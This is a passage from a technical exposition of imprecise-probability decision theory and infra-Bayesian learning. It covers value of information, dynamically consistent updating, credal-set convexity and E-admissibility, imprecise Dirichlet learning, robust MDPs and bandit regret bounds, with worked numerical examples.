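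The conflict disappears if the agent evaluates complete plans before the information arrives. *Value of Information under Imprecise Probabilities* (Iskandar 2026) therefore defines the value of information as the value of the best plan that can use the information minus the value of the best option without it. This difference cannot be negative, because a plan can ignore the information. In the ticket example, the plan of buying after either report is still worth 10 cents.

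Iskandar distinguishes this value from the range of ordinary values of information, which are calculated separately for each distribution in the credal set. Under the worst-case rule, it can exceed every value in that range. Suppose an agent can bet that the unknown bit is 0 or that it is 1, and a correct bet pays $1. Each bet has a lower expectation of zero, but an agent that knew the bit would be sure to win, so the information is worth $1. Under any single distribution, the information is worth at most 50 cents, because the better bet already wins at least half the time. If the agent may also choose its bet by tossing a fair coin, it can secure an expected 50 cents without the information, so the information is then worth only 50 cents. A modeller deciding whether to pay for a measurement should therefore specify the decision rule and the available options, including whether the agent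 may randomise.

An agent that evaluates plans in advance may not follow the plan it chooses. If it conditions each distribution once the report arrives and applies the worst-case rule again, it no longer wants to buy the ticket, so it abandons the plan.

### The infra-Bayesian update

An agent is *dynamically consistent* if its choices after receiving evidence agree with the plan it judged best beforehand. Infra-Bayesianism changes the update rule to achieve this. The ticket example has four plans:

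| Plan | Lower expectation |
|---|---|
| Buy after either report | 10 cents |
| Buy only after a match | −20 cents |
| Buy only after a mismatch | −20 cents |
| Never buy | 0 |

An agent that buys only after a match does worst if the bit is 0, because a match then means tails. An agent that buys only after a mismatch does worst if the bit is 1, because a mismatch then means tails. An agent that buys in both cases is hedged, since for either value of the bit it wins after one report and loses after the other. Conditioning on a match removes the mismatch case, so the agent is no longer hedged.

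The infra-Bayesian update keeps the payoff from the histories that the evidence ruled out. Let h be the original infradistribution. Let L be 1 where the evidence holds and 0 elsewhere, and let g be the payoff the agent would have received if the evidence had not occurred. The updated value of a payoff f is

[h(Lf + (1 − L)g) − h((1 − L)g)] / [h(L + (1 − L)g) − h((1 − L)g)].

The first term is the original value of a plan that yields f if the evidence occurs and g if it does not. The other terms only shift and rescale the result so that constant payoffs of 0 and 1 keep those values. The updated model therefore ranks the agent's remaining options in the same order as the original model ranked the plans that contain them. Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler published an equivalent rule in 1993, stated in terms of preferences between actions.

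Suppose the agent hears "match" and would have bought the ticket after a mismatch. Buying is now worth (0.1 + 0.2)/(0.3 + 0.2) = 0.6 dollars and refusing is worth 0, so the agent carries out its plan. For each β, its new belief state contains a distribution with probability β of heads, paired with a guaranteed payoff of 1 − β. The distributions that are worst for the ticket now have the largest guaranteed payoffs, because under them buying after a mismatch would have paid well. A credal set cannot record these payoffs, which is why infradistributions need to be more general.

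If the agent would have refused the ticket after a mismatch, g is 0. The update then gives heads an interval of 0 to 1, and the agent also refuses after a match. Dynamic consistency keeps the agent to its plan even if the plan is bad, so the agent has to find the best plan first.

With g = 0, the rule gives the same result as conditioning each distribution if all the distributions give the evidence the same probability, as they do here. Otherwise the results can differ. In the three-urn story, the lower probability of a red first ball given a red second ball is 0.15/0.30 = 0.5 under this rule, but 0.3 when the agent conditions each distribution.

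The rule has a drawback for a modular agent, because evidence about one part can change how the agent values bets on a strongly independent part. Suppose a fair coin is strongly independent of urn 1, and on tails the agent would have held a ticket that pays $1 if the ball from urn 1 is white. The coin lands heads, and the agent considers a ticket that pays $1 if the ball is red. By itself this ticket has a lower expectation of 0.5, but after the update the agent values it at (0.5 − 0.1)/0.5 = 0.8, because it hedges the ticket in the tails branch. The update leaves a strongly independent part unchanged only if the payoff in the ruled-out histories does not depend on that part. Otherwise the agent must also consult its plans to update its components.

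### Updating a model built in stages

In ordinary probability, any joint distribution of X and Y splits into a distribution for X and a conditional distribution for Y given each value of X. The infra-Bayesian counterpart is a model built in stages, with an infradistribution for X and another for Y given each value of X, nested in that order. The direct product is the special case where the infradistribution for Y is the same for every value of X.

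The *infra-disintegration theorem* states that a model built in stages can still be written in stages after an update. For each value of X, the new second stage is the old one, updated using the evidence and the ruled-out payoff for that value. The new first stage adjusts for how strongly each value of X supported the evidence, and for the payoff the agent would have received if the evidence had not occurred. In the example of the coin and the bit, with the bit as the first stage and g = 0, the bit is still completely unknown after a match, and the coin is certain to equal it. The theorem also covers an agent that has beliefs about hidden states and, for each state, beliefs about what it will observe.

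But some joint models don't split into stages, including the strongly independent model of the two urns. Its first stage would have to be K₁, and its second stage K₂ after either colour. Nesting these gives the irrelevant natural extension, in which the lower probability of a match is 0.30, compared with 0.38 under strong independence. An agent can keep strong independence by storing a table of named unknowns and updating it row by row. Each row is an ordinary distribution, so it splits into stages both before and after the evidence.

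## Choosing an action with the joint model

An agent that keeps its joint model as a table of named unknowns has one distribution for each row. An agent that keeps the convex hull of those distributions also has every mixture of them. The two agents have the same lower and upper expectations for every option, but under some decision rules they choose differently from the same set of options.

The mixtures matter because they usually contain a correlation that the original distributions lack. Mix P₁ × Q₁ and P₂ × Q₂ with weights w and 1 − w. The probability of a pair (x, y) then differs from the product of the mixture's own marginals by

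w(1 − w)(P₁(x) − P₂(x))(Q₁(y) − Q₂(y)).

A genuine mixture therefore factorises only if the two products share a marginal. In Jeffrey's example, the difference is 1/4 × 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/36, which equals 5/18 − 1/4.

### A safe option between two bets

Suppose two independent trials have the same chance of success, which is either 0.1 or 0.9. Option A pays 1 if both succeed, B pays 1 if both fail, and C pays 0.6 for certain.

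| Expected value | Chance 0.1 | Chance 0.9 | Even mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.41 |
| B | 0.81 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| C | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

An option is *E-admissible* if it is best, or tied for best, under at least one distribution in the set. C is not best under either chance, so an agent that considers only E-admissible options has to take A or B. In the hull, C is best under every mixture that gives the chance of 0.9 a weight between 0.2625 and 0.7375, so the agent may take C.

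Under the worst-case rule, the agent chooses C with either set, because C has a lower expectation of 0.6 and the others have 0.01. The two sets would also lead to the same choice from any other menu. The rule uses only lower expectations, and *Reversible Imprecise Markov Chains* (2025) points out that these identify a credal set only if it is closed and convex. The infra-Bayesian agents that Aryal and colleagues built also plan by lower expectation, so replacing a set with its convex hull would not change their plans.

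Two other common rules give the same result for both sets. Under *minimax regret*, the agent compares each option with the best one under each distribution and picks the option with the smallest maximum shortfall. C falls short by at most 0.21, and A and B by up to 0.80. An option's shortfall is largest at an extreme point, so adding mixtures changes nothing. Under *maximality*, the agent rejects an option only if some other single option has a higher expected value under every distribution. Neither A nor B beats C under both chances, so C stays. An option that beats another under both chances also beats it under every mixture of them, so using the hull does not change which options are rejected.

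The results depend on how much C pays:

| C pays | Worst-case rule | Maximality | E-admissible in the hull | E-admissible without mixtures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | C | A, B, C | A, B | A, B |
| 0.60 | C | A, B, C | A, B, C | A, B |
| 0.85 | C | C | C | C |

When C yields 0.30, tossing a fair coin to choose between A and B has a higher expected payoff, 0.41 under either chance. An agent that could toss the coin would therefore no longer choose C under the worst-case rule or maximality. When C yields 0.60, adding the coin toss does not rule it out, and only E-admissibility without mixtures excludes C.

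That exclusion looks reckless, since the agent turns down a sure 0.6 for a bet that may be worth 0.01. Someone who thought the two chances equally likely would take C, and the even mixture represents that person's belief. The trials are correlated in the mixture because a success on one is evidence that the chance is 0.9, not because one trial affects the other.

Whether the mixtures belong in the set therefore depends on what its members represent. If they are opinions that the agent could reasonably adopt, there is no reason to exclude a mixture, which is a compromise between them. If they are hypotheses about the chance, a mixture is not one of them, which is De Bock's reason for leaving mixtures out. E-admissibility is then a poor rule for the final choice, because it can exclude a hedge that protects the agent whichever hypothesis is true.

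### The case against convexity

The philosopher Isaac Levi proposed E-admissibility and argued that credal sets should be convex. In 1992 Kyburg and Michael Pittarelli used E-admissibility to argue against requiring convexity. Cozman describes their example, which has three states and two distributions, P₁ = (1/8, 3/4, 1/8) and P₂ = (3/4, 1/8, 1/8).

| Option | Payoffs in the three states | Value under P₁ | Value under P₂ | Value under the even mixture |
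|---|---|---|---|---|
| a₁ | 3, 3, 4 | 3.125 | 3.125 | 3.125 |
| a₂ | 2.5, 3.5, 5 | 3.5625 | 2.9375 | 3.25 |
| a₃ | 1, 5, 4 | 4.375 | 1.875 | 3.125 |

Only a₁ and a₃ are E-admissible under the two distributions, but a₂ is also E-admissible under their convex hull. The worst-case rule selects a₁, so the option the hull adds is not always the most cautious one. Kyburg and Pittarelli concluded that agents should give up convexity and require every distribution in the set to factorise, a condition called complete independence.

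Most researchers had seen no behavioural reason to distinguish a set of probabilities from its convex hull. *Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts* (2025) notes that many still assume convexity to keep beliefs consistent with rational choice, although the definition of a credal set does not require it.

Mixtures can also change how much information seems to be worth. Suppose the agent can learn the results of both trials before it chooses between A, B and C, where C pays 0.6. It would take A after two successes, B after two failures and C otherwise, so its expected payoff would be 0.82 + 0.18 × 0.6 = 0.928. Under either chance, it expects 0.81 without the information, so the information is worth 0.118. Under the even mixture, it expects only 0.6 without the information, so the information is worth 0.328. For a hull built from finitely many distributions, Iskandar proves that the value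 of perfect information is lowest at one of those distributions but may be highest at a mixture. If learning the results costs 0.2, it is worthwhile only if the agent also considers the mixtures.

### Multiplying before mixing

Even an agent that uses the worst-case rule can choose the wrong action if it takes the hull too early. In the repetition example from Couso and colleagues, where two urns have the same unknown composition, taking the hull before multiplying raises the ticket's upper expectation from 1.120 to 1.125. If someone offers 1.122 for the ticket, the agent should sell, but it refuses because the offer is below 1.125.

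The error is small here because the possible chances are close together. It is much larger with chances of 0.1 and 0.9. The two trials agree with probability 0.82 under either chance, so the agent should pay up to 82 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if they agree. If the agent takes the hull of the chances before multiplying, its set includes a chance of 0.5, under which the trials agree only half the time, so it pays at most 50 cents. Taking the hull after multiplying keeps the value at 82 cents.

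Under E-admissibility, the agent can also make the opposite mistake. Suppose the shared chance really could be anything from 0.1 to 0.9, but the agent stores only the two ends. At a chance of 0.5, A and B are each worth 0.25, so C is best under a distribution that factorises. The agent wrongly rules out C because it left out the middle of the range.

### A judgement that no pair of options can express

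Seidenfeld objects to convexity because pairwise preferences cannot express some judgements of independence. An agent with a credal set prefers one option to another if the first has a higher expected value under every distribution in the set. A credal set and its convex hull give the same preferences, so these preferences cannot show that every distribution in the set factorises.

In the example with two trials, the agent may choose one of four bets on the second trial before the first takes place, or decline them all. Each bet is to buy or sell a ticket that pays $1 if the second trial succeeds. Two of the bets, one to buy and one to sell, are at a price of 82 cents and are void if the first trial fails. The other two are at a price of 18 cents and are void if the first trial succeeds.

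| Choice | Chance 0.1 | Chance 0.9 | Even mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy, at either price | −7.2 cents | 7.2 cents | 0 |
| Sell, at either price | 7.2 cents | −7.2 cents | 0 |
| No bet | 0 | 0 | 0 |

No single bet is better than declining under both chances, so a list of pairwise preferences contains no preference between the options on this menu. But under each chance some bet is better than declining, so an agent that uses E-admissibility without mixtures rejects declining. The hull includes the even mixture, under which all five options are equally good, so an agent that uses the hull may decline.

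Cozman turns a similar example of Seidenfeld's into a general test. If the agent rejects at least one of the five options whenever the two prices differ, the trials are independent under every distribution in its set. This is because a dependent distribution gives the second trial one probability of success after a success and a different one after a failure. If these are the two prices, every bet is worth zero and the agent has no grounds to reject any option.

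### Choice functions and the price of irrelevant information

A *choice function* specifies which options the agent rejects from every finite menu, including the menu of all five. De Bock and de Cooman take rejecting an option to mean that at least one other option on the menu is better, though the agent may not know which. Choice functions can therefore express that at least one of several bets is better than nothing, whereas pairwise preferences can only express which particular bets are.

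Seidenfeld and colleagues proposed axioms for such choices. One axiom requires an agent that rejects an option to still reject it when the menu grows. Another requires an agent that rejects an option from a menu that includes random mixtures of the others to also reject it when the mixtures are unavailable. Maximality violates the second axiom when C pays 0.30, because the agent rejects C only if it can toss a coin between A and B. Cozman reports that the full set of axioms gives non-convex sets of distributions the behavioural foundation they had lacked.

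Seidenfeld's rule against paying for irrelevant information applies when an agent has three options. It can take either of two bets on Y, or pay a fee to have the value of X determine which bet it takes. The agent must reject the third option, however small the fee. If every distribution factorises, agents that use E-admissibility will satisfy this condition, but agents with other decision rules can still violate it.

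A ticket wins 50 cents if the ball from urn 2 is red and loses 50 cents if it is white. Its expected value lies between −20 and 20 cents. The agent can take the ticket, refuse it, or pay 5 cents to let an unrelated fair coin decide. Paying for the coin has an expected value 5 cents higher than taking the ticket if the chance of red is 0.3, and 5 cents higher than refusing if the chance is 0.7. Neither taking nor refusing the ticket is better than paying for the coin under every distribution, so maximality allows the agent to pay.

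The worst-case rule can lead an agent to pay for a random choice. Each side of this bet has a lower expectation of −20 cents, but letting the coin pick the side gives an expected value of zero whatever the urn contains. An agent that must take one side would therefore pay up to 20 cents for the toss.

De Bock and de Cooman prove that Seidenfeld's condition has a strong consequence for a broad class of choice functions, which includes both maximality and E-admissibility and is subject to a continuity condition. If an agent would bet both for and against some event about X at some positive odds, and judges X irrelevant to Y in Seidenfeld's sense, it must use E-admissibility for every choice that depends only on Y. For example, an agent that judges a single coin toss in Ghent irrelevant to whether Seidenfeld has pickled herring for breakfast must use E-admissibility for all bets on the breakfast.

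This could count as an argument for E-admissibility, but it is only as strong as Seidenfeld's condition, which at least one of the two authors doubts. The bet on urn 2 supports that doubt. The agent pays for the coin toss as a hedge, not because it thinks the coin carries information about the urn, and a definition of irrelevance should not forbid hedging.

### Epistemic independence for choice functions

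*Independent natural extension for choice functions* (Van Camp, Blackwell and Konek, 2023) extends the epistemic definition instead. X is irrelevant to Y if no information about X changes which options the agent rejects from any menu of bets on Y. The paper also constructs the least informative joint choice function that has the given parts and makes X and Y irrelevant to each other.

Complete independence satisfies their definition if every outcome has a positive probability under every distribution. But their construction does not produce complete independence from ordinary parts. If each part contains only pairwise preferences, so does the joint model, and it can include a rejection of "no bet" only if some single bet is better. A modeller who wants complete independence has to add it as a separate judgement.

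Neither Seidenfeld's condition nor the epistemic one implies the other. If an agent knows nothing about X or Y, it also knows nothing about the pair under this construction. Learning X then changes none of its choices about Y, but the agent does not reject paying a fee to have the value of X determine which of two bets on Y it takes.

The reverse case needs probabilities that are zero or differ by infinitely little. Van Camp and colleagues imagine a factory that makes fair coins and coins whose bias towards heads is smaller than any positive real number. Learning that a coin is biased makes an even bet on heads attractive, so the coin's type is epistemically relevant to the toss. But the advantage is too small to justify any fee, so Seidenfeld's condition holds. Under the conditions of De Bock and de Cooman's theorem, if there are finitely many outcomes and all have positive probability,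 Seidenfeld's condition implies complete factorisation, so the reverse case cannot occur.

Both conditions hold for the two trials with a shared chance of 0.1 or 0.9, since each distribution factorises. A modeller who believes that the chances are unlinked must therefore add that as a separate assumption, whichever condition the model uses. There is also no known way to construct the least informative joint choice function under the requirement that learning about some variables doesn't change choices about any group of the others. For lower expectations, the independent natural extension gives the least informative joint model that meets this requirement.

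### What to store for each rule

| What the agent will do | What it has to store |
|---|---|
| Use the worst-case rule, minimax regret or maximality on a finished joint model | The convex hull, or just its extreme points |
| Use E-admissibility, with members as hypotheses about chances | Every distribution in the original set, with no added mixtures |
| Use E-admissibility, with members as opinions it could adopt | The convex hull |
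| Report the range of the value of information | The same set as for E-admissibility |
| Express "at least one of these is better" when no set of distributions fits its choices | A choice function |
| Add components or reuse them later | The components and their named unknowns, with the hull taken only when it needs an answer |

Under complete independence, the agent can store the original set without writing out a long list, by keeping K₁ and K₂ and multiplying their members when a choice arises. If the original set is a finite list, the agent can check E-admissibility by comparing the options under each distribution. The 2025 theorem of Dąbrowska and colleagues also covers agents with finite lists, so components stored as finite lists can share variables. An agent that has not settled on a rule should keep the original set, because it can always take the hull later. It can recover the extreme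 points from the hull, but not which of the other distributions were in the set.

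## Learning the components separately in an agent that acts over time

An agent usually has to learn its components from data before it can store or join them. For a single yes-or-no variable, it can use the rule that adds s imaginary observations to the real ones. With s = 2, four successes in eight trials give an interval of 0.4 to 0.6 for the probability that the next trial succeeds. Walley introduced the rule in 1996 as the *imprecise Dirichlet model*, and *Direct Nonparametric Predictive Inference Classification Trees* (2021) notes that s determines how quickly the two bounds converge.

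The rule comes from a set of ordinary Bayesian priors. Each is a beta distribution over the unknown chance of success, or a Dirichlet distribution if there are more than two outcomes. After k successes in n trials, a beta prior with mean t and the weight of s observations gives another success a probability of (k + st)/(n + s). All the priors share one s, but t can be anywhere between 0 and 1, and the ends of that range give the two bounds. According to *A Survey on Uncertainty Reasoning and Quantification for Decision Making* (2022), Walley suggested an s of at most 2.

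That choice is disputed. *A robust Bayesian approach to modelling epistemic uncertainty in common-cause failure models* (2013) concludes that the model with s = 2 learns too fast when an event has never occurred. For example, 98 trials without a failure would put the probability of failure at 0.02 or less. The paper's more general model restricts t to a range and lets s vary. If t is between 0.4 and 0.6 and s is between 2 and 8, four successes in eight trials put the probability of success between 0.45 and 0.55, while eight in eight put it between 0.70 and 0.92. The second interval is wider because the data conflict with the prior, which is a useful warning that the data or the prior may be wrong.

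### Why complete ignorance never ends

An agent learns almost nothing if it starts with the set of every possible prior over the chance of success, though that set might seem a more honest starting point. One prior in the set puts all its probability on a chance of 0.05, and another puts all of it on 0.95. Four successes in eight trials are possible under both, so conditioning changes neither. After any record that contains both successes and failures, however long, the interval for the probability of success on the next trial still runs from 0 to 1.

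An agent using the imprecise Dirichlet model can learn because the model leaves out such stubborn priors. The agent starts out ignorant about the first trial, for which its interval is 0 to 1, but it expects trials to resemble each other. Without this expectation, it would have no reason to treat past trials as evidence about the next one. With s = 2, the first two trials differ with probability 4t(1 − t)/3, which is at most 1/3. Before seeing any data, the agent would therefore pay up to about 67 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if they agree.

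Even with this much structure, the agent can fail to learn if it sees the trials only through an unreliable sensor. Suppose the sensor is wrong one time in a hundred and reports eight successes in a row. Eight errors are very improbable, but some priors in the set have a mean so close to 0 that eight errors are still the better explanation. The lower probability that the next trial really succeeds therefore stays at 0, and priors with means close to 1 likewise keep the upper probability at 1. More reports do not help, because the set always contains a more extreme prior. *Limits of Learning about a Categorical Latent Variable under Prior Near-Ignorance* (2009) covers learning about hidden variables of this kind. In this example, the agent can learn if it keeps t away from 0 and 1, say between 0.01 and 0.99.

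An agent that judges successive trials irrelevant to each other cannot learn from them, because irrelevance means that its interval for the next trial stays the same whatever the earlier results were. When statisticians call repeated coin flips independent, they mean independent given the coin's chance of heads. To someone who doesn't know that chance, each flip is relevant to the next.

Whether trials of the same machine are independent is a separate judgement from whether trials of different machines are. To learn about a machine, an agent must let the results of some trials change its beliefs about other trials of that machine, even if they don't affect its beliefs about unrelated machines. If it treats every pair of variables in its world model as epistemically independent, including repeated observations of the same thing, it will never update any of the model's components.

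### Fitting the parts alone or together

Suppose machine A succeeded in four of eight trials and machine B in five of eight. The agent can fit each machine by itself, with its own prior mean. It can use a common set of priors, in which both machines have the same unknown prior mean t. Or it can assume that both have the same chance of success and pool the data. With s = 2, the results are:

| Method | A succeeds | B succeeds | B's probability minus A's | An untested machine C succeeds |
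|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate priors | 0.40–0.60 | 0.50–0.70 | −0.10 to 0.30 | 0–1 |
| Same unknown t | 0.40–0.60 | 0.50–0.70 | exactly 0.10 | 0–1 |
| Same chance | 0.50–0.61 | 0.50–0.61 | 0 | 0.50–0.61 |

Separate fitting loses information about how A and B compare. Their intervals overlap, so an agent that uses maximality may choose either machine. If both machines depend on the same unknown t, B is better by 0.10 under every prior, and the agent rejects A. The intervals are identical in the two rows, so someone who receives only the intervals can't tell which method produced them. An agent that stores its components as tables of named unknowns can keep the information by using the same name for t in both.

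Using a common t does not make A's trials informative about B. B's interval depends only on B's record, because conditioning updates each prior separately and leaves the set of possible values of t unchanged. A's trials can affect B's interval only if the individual priors treat the two chances as correlated. Pooling does this in the most extreme way, and it is the only one of the three methods that gives any information about machine C. But if the true chances are 0.3 and 0.8, and both machines have equally many trials, the pooled interval narrows around 0.55 and excludes both true chances.

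None of the three methods uses records of A and B from the same occasion, so none can detect a common cause, such as the freezing nights that delayed ambulances.

### Planning when each state has its own unknowns

In an agent that acts over time, a component often describes how one state leads to the next. In a *Markov decision process*, the probability of each next state depends only on the current state and action. A robust version replaces these probabilities with sets of probabilities, and the agent looks for the policy whose worst-case outcome is best.

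Planners usually assume *rectangularity*: nature, the imaginary opponent, picks a distribution separately for each state and action, and no pick restricts another. The agent can then plan backwards from the end, as in the credal chains. If V(x′) is the guaranteed value from the next state x′ onwards, the value of the current state x is

V(x) = maxₐ min_P [r(x, a) + Σ P(x′)V(x′)],

where r is the immediate reward and P ranges over the credal set for x and action a. This is *dynamic programming*. It needs one small minimisation for each state and action at each step, however many policies there are.

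The drawback of rectangularity is that it discards every link between unknowns in different states. Suppose a boat trip has an outward and a return leg, each taking one hour with the wind behind and three hours against it. The wind's direction is unknown but stays the same all day, so the round trip takes exactly four hours. In a rectangular model the wind may be against the boat both ways, so the worst case is six hours. An agent that plans for the worst case would therefore choose a train that takes five hours for the round trip, and lose an hour.

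*Reversible Imprecise Markov Chains* distinguishes three readings of an imprecise chain, in which the transition probabilities are unknown but fixed, may change at every step, or may depend on the whole history. Each reading allows strictly more processes than the one before it. Under the second and third readings, the paper identifies separately specified rows, which is rectangularity for a chain without actions, as the key to tractable calculation.

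Splitting a learned component into rows can also lose links inside it, as happened to Vejnarová's two-variable component when a credal network stored it in pieces.

One way to restore a link is to add the shared unknown to the state, so that "at the far harbour" becomes "at the far harbour with a west wind". With k shared yes-or-no unknowns, this multiplies the number of states by up to 2ᵏ. When unknowns are shared, no method can always calculate the lower expected payoff in polynomial time unless P = NP. The proof uses a logical formula whose clauses each have three variables. A process picks a clause at random, reads its variables one after another, and gives the agent a payoff of 1 if they make the clause false. Each variable is an unknown with the same value wherever it appears. The lower expected payoff is 0 exactly when some setting of the variables makes every clause true, so calculating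 it would solve a standard NP-complete problem. The rectangular version gives each clause its own copies of the variables. Its lower expectation is easy to calculate, but it is always 0, whether or not the formula can be satisfied.

Rectangularity by itself does not prevent learning, since the distribution for a state could be unknown but fixed. But if nature may choose the distribution again on every visit, the agent can learn nothing about the next visit from past ones, just as when it judges successive trials irrelevant to one another.

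### Hypotheses that constrain only part of the world

Infra-Bayesian learning theory keeps an opponent that chooses afresh and gives the agent something else to learn, namely which credal set the opponent has to choose from. Kosoy (2024), in *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits*, studies this for *bandits*, problems in which an agent repeatedly picks an option, or "arm", and sees an outcome. A hypothesis assigns a credal set to each arm. In every round, the opponent may pick any distribution from the set that the true hypothesis assigns to the chosen arm. The agent's *regret* over N rounds is

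N × (highest lower expectation of any arm under the true hypothesis) − (expected total reward).

The benchmark is what an agent could guarantee if it knew the true hypothesis but not the opponent's choices. This standard is modest because it doesn't penalise the agent for missing patterns that the hypothesis leaves open.

In one of Kosoy's examples, a doctor adjusts a patient's medication every month. The hypotheses specify the probability of symptom A under each treatment and the probability of symptom C given each combination of A and B. They place no constraint on symptom B, which may depend on the patient's history in ways nobody understands. The agent can still learn the parameters for A and C, and plans for the worst behaviour of B.

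Another example shows how a partial hypothesis can keep a link between unknowns. A town has one road to the beach and one to the cinema, and a third road crosses both at traffic lights. The hypotheses fix the expected traffic on the third road and the expected total for the beach and the cinema, but not how that total divides. If every light lasts 60 seconds, Kosoy's formula for the total waiting time reduces to 15 × (beach + cinema + 2 × third road), with traffic on each road scaled to lie between 0 and 1. If the beach and cinema traffic adds up to 0.6 and the third road's traffic is 0.5, the wait is 24 however people split between the beach and the cinema. An agent that had learned the beach and cinema traffic separately, each as an interval from 0 to 0.6, would plan for a wait of 33.

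Kosoy proves that regret in both examples grows no faster than √N, apart from logarithmic factors. The average shortfall per round therefore shrinks towards zero, and a hundred times as many rounds reduce it about tenfold. The proof relies on four assumptions:

1. A hypothesis constrains only the expected outcome. Extra coordinates can encode other features of the distribution, such as its variance.
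2. The constraints are equations, not inequalities.
3. The reward is a convex function of the outcome and does not change too steeply.
4. A limited number of unknown parameters describe all the hypotheses, and the constraints are linear in those parameters.

The second assumption is awkward for an agent that learns its components separately, because an interval such as 0.4 to 0.6 is a pair of inequalities. Kosoy adopted the assumption to make the proof easier, but also reports that simple bandits whose hypotheses are inequalities on the expected reward often have poor regret bounds. The problem does not arise when there are few arms, because existing algorithms for adversarial bandits work without any structure in the hypotheses. But an agent that plans over many components has very many possible plans.

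*Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025) tightens the regret bound. Let Z be the number of dimensions of the hypothesis space, W the number of dimensions of the space of constraints, and T the number of rounds. The earlier bound was proportional to Z²√(WT), and the new one to Z√(WT). When Z is 10, this change divides the bound by 10 and the number of rounds needed to guarantee a given average regret by 100. Both bounds also contain a factor that grows when a constraint meets the set of possible outcomes only near its edge. The framework covers bandits and reinforcement learning with a finite number of states, but the paper does not address how much computation a learner needs.

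### How much the learner has to compute

*On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (Kosoy and Pathak, 2026) gives the first algorithm for this setting that runs in polynomial time and keeps regret near √T. The algorithm applies when the set of arms and the set of outcomes are each a Euclidean ball, and each hypothesis is a system of linear equations relating the arm to the expected outcome.

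The learner keeps an ellipsoid that represents the combinations of arm and expected outcome it has found to be possible. It plays the arm whose worst case inside the ellipsoid is best. This is optimistic, since the true constraints may allow worse outcomes that it hasn't seen yet. If the average outcome then falls clearly outside the ellipsoid, the learner enlarges the ellipsoid to include it. Every enlargement increases the volume by at least a constant factor, so there can only be a logarithmic number of them. If there is no enlargement, the outcomes were about as good as the learner expected. The learner may never discover some of the constraints, but it loses nothing, because the opponent's choices never make those constraints matter.

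A simple version plays each arm for a fixed block of rounds and has regret of about T^(2/3). The AI model GPT-6 Astra, working from the two researchers' notes, improved this to √T. The improved version checks the average after every round and ends the block as soon as the evidence against the ellipsoid is strong enough.

Small changes make the problem NP-hard. One is to replace the ball of outcomes with a simplex, the generalisation of a triangle to any number of dimensions. The probability distributions over a finite list of outcomes form a simplex, so components with a few discrete outcomes, such as the urns or the rain, fall under this hard case. Another is to let the arms form a general polytope. In these cases even planning is hard, so an agent that already knows the true hypothesis still takes too long to find the best arm. Kosoy and Pathak also construct a case where planning is easy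 but learning is hard. An agent could therefore have a joint model that it can plan with efficiently but cannot feasibly learn.

### What the first experiments found

Aryal and colleagues built a working infra-Bayesian agent for problems without states, in which every round is a fresh choice between the same options. They first gave it a single ordinary prior and ran it on four two-armed bandits. Its choices and regret exactly matched those of a standard Bayesian agent.

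Aryal and colleagues then gave the agent two arms whose chances of giving a reward of 1 could change in every round, within 0.3 to 0.7 for the first arm and 0.4 to 0.8 for the second. The agent always chose the second arm, which guarantees an average reward of at least 0.4 per round. If the chances are 0.7 and 0.4 in every round, it loses 0.3 per round compared with the better arm. An agent that always chose the first arm could lose 0.5 per round. The comparison with Bayesian agents is weaker than it looks, because their priors put all the probability on one corner of the allowed range, where each arm's chance is at one end of its interval. Aryal and colleagues acknowledge that a Bayesian agent with a uniform prior would also have chosen the second arm. Neither kind of agent learns anything in this test, and regret grows in proportion to the number of rounds.

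The agent does learn in their "trap" bandit. One arm gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, and the agent does not know which is which. In a risky world, the arm with the higher probability of reward also has a small chance of losing 1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent has an ordinary prior over which arm is more likely to give the reward, but it has no prior over whether the world is risky. The table shows results for the infra-Bayesian agent and for Bayesian agents that pick the arm with the highest expected reward.

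| Worlds that are risky | Agent | Runs with a catastrophe | Median regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, expects 99% risky | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, expects 1% risky | 65% | 609.6 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 |
| 1% | Bayesian, expects 1% risky | 1.5% | 0.4 |

The infra-Bayesian agent avoids the disaster that a badly wrong prior can cause, but it does no better than a Bayesian agent with a correct prior. In mostly safe worlds, its median regret is about a hundred times the Bayesian agent's, because it keeps avoiding the better arm. Someone with good evidence about how common risky worlds are should give it to the agent as an ordinary probability.

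The experiments also fit components both separately and jointly. In the basic bandits, the agent keeps a separate record for each arm, which Aryal and colleagues justify by assuming that one arm carries no information about another. The trap bandit needs joint hypotheses because exactly one arm is the better one. In a safe world, one success on the first arm lowers the second arm's expected chance of success from 0.50 to 0.42, whereas separate records would leave it at 0.50.

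### Languages for building hypotheses

All these learners start with a class of hypotheses that someone has already written down. Writing down hypotheses about a world with many parts requires a compositional language. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* calls such a language *frugal* if planning and learning remain feasible, and it lists three starting points.

*Compositional polytope-MDPs*, mentioned earlier, are a language for describing Markov decision processes that allows planning in polynomial time. They can combine separate parts and also arrange processes by time scale. As of 2023, regret bounds for them were still future work.

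*String machines* build automata out of diagrams of boxes and wires. Cataltepe and Kosoy motivate them by noting that the time needed to learn an automaton usually grows with its number of states, which can be exponentially larger than the length of a short description of it. They prove conditions under which a string machine runs in polynomial time. This bounds the time needed to run a hypothesis but does not show how to learn one.

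*Infra-Bayesian logic* is the only one of the three designed for imprecise beliefs. Its statements represent belief states. "And" intersects two belief states, and "or" takes the convex hull of their union. If two statements describe different variables, joining them with "and" gives the free product, so a modeller who believes the parts are independent has to add that assumption separately.

The discontinuity of intersection is one of the obstacles to a semantics for the full logic, and it would also be a problem for a learner. With three possible outcomes, a credal set can be a line segment in the triangle of distributions. Two identical segments intersect in the whole segment, but if one tilts slightly, they meet at a single point. A tiny error in one learned component can therefore turn an imprecise joint belief into a falsely precise one. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* mentions hints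 that a simple version of the logic might be easier to compute with than ordinary propositional logic, but the question was still open.

The most complete result on learning compositional structure concerns sequences with no randomness. *Stringological sequence prediction I* (Kosoy, 2026) measures how repetitive a sequence is by the size of the smallest *straight-line program* that produces it. Such a program is a list of rules in which each symbol stands for a string of simpler symbols, so it can define a block once and reuse it many times. A closely related measure comes from LZ77, a standard compression method that cuts the sequence into phrases, each either a new symbol or a copy of an earlier part of the sequence.

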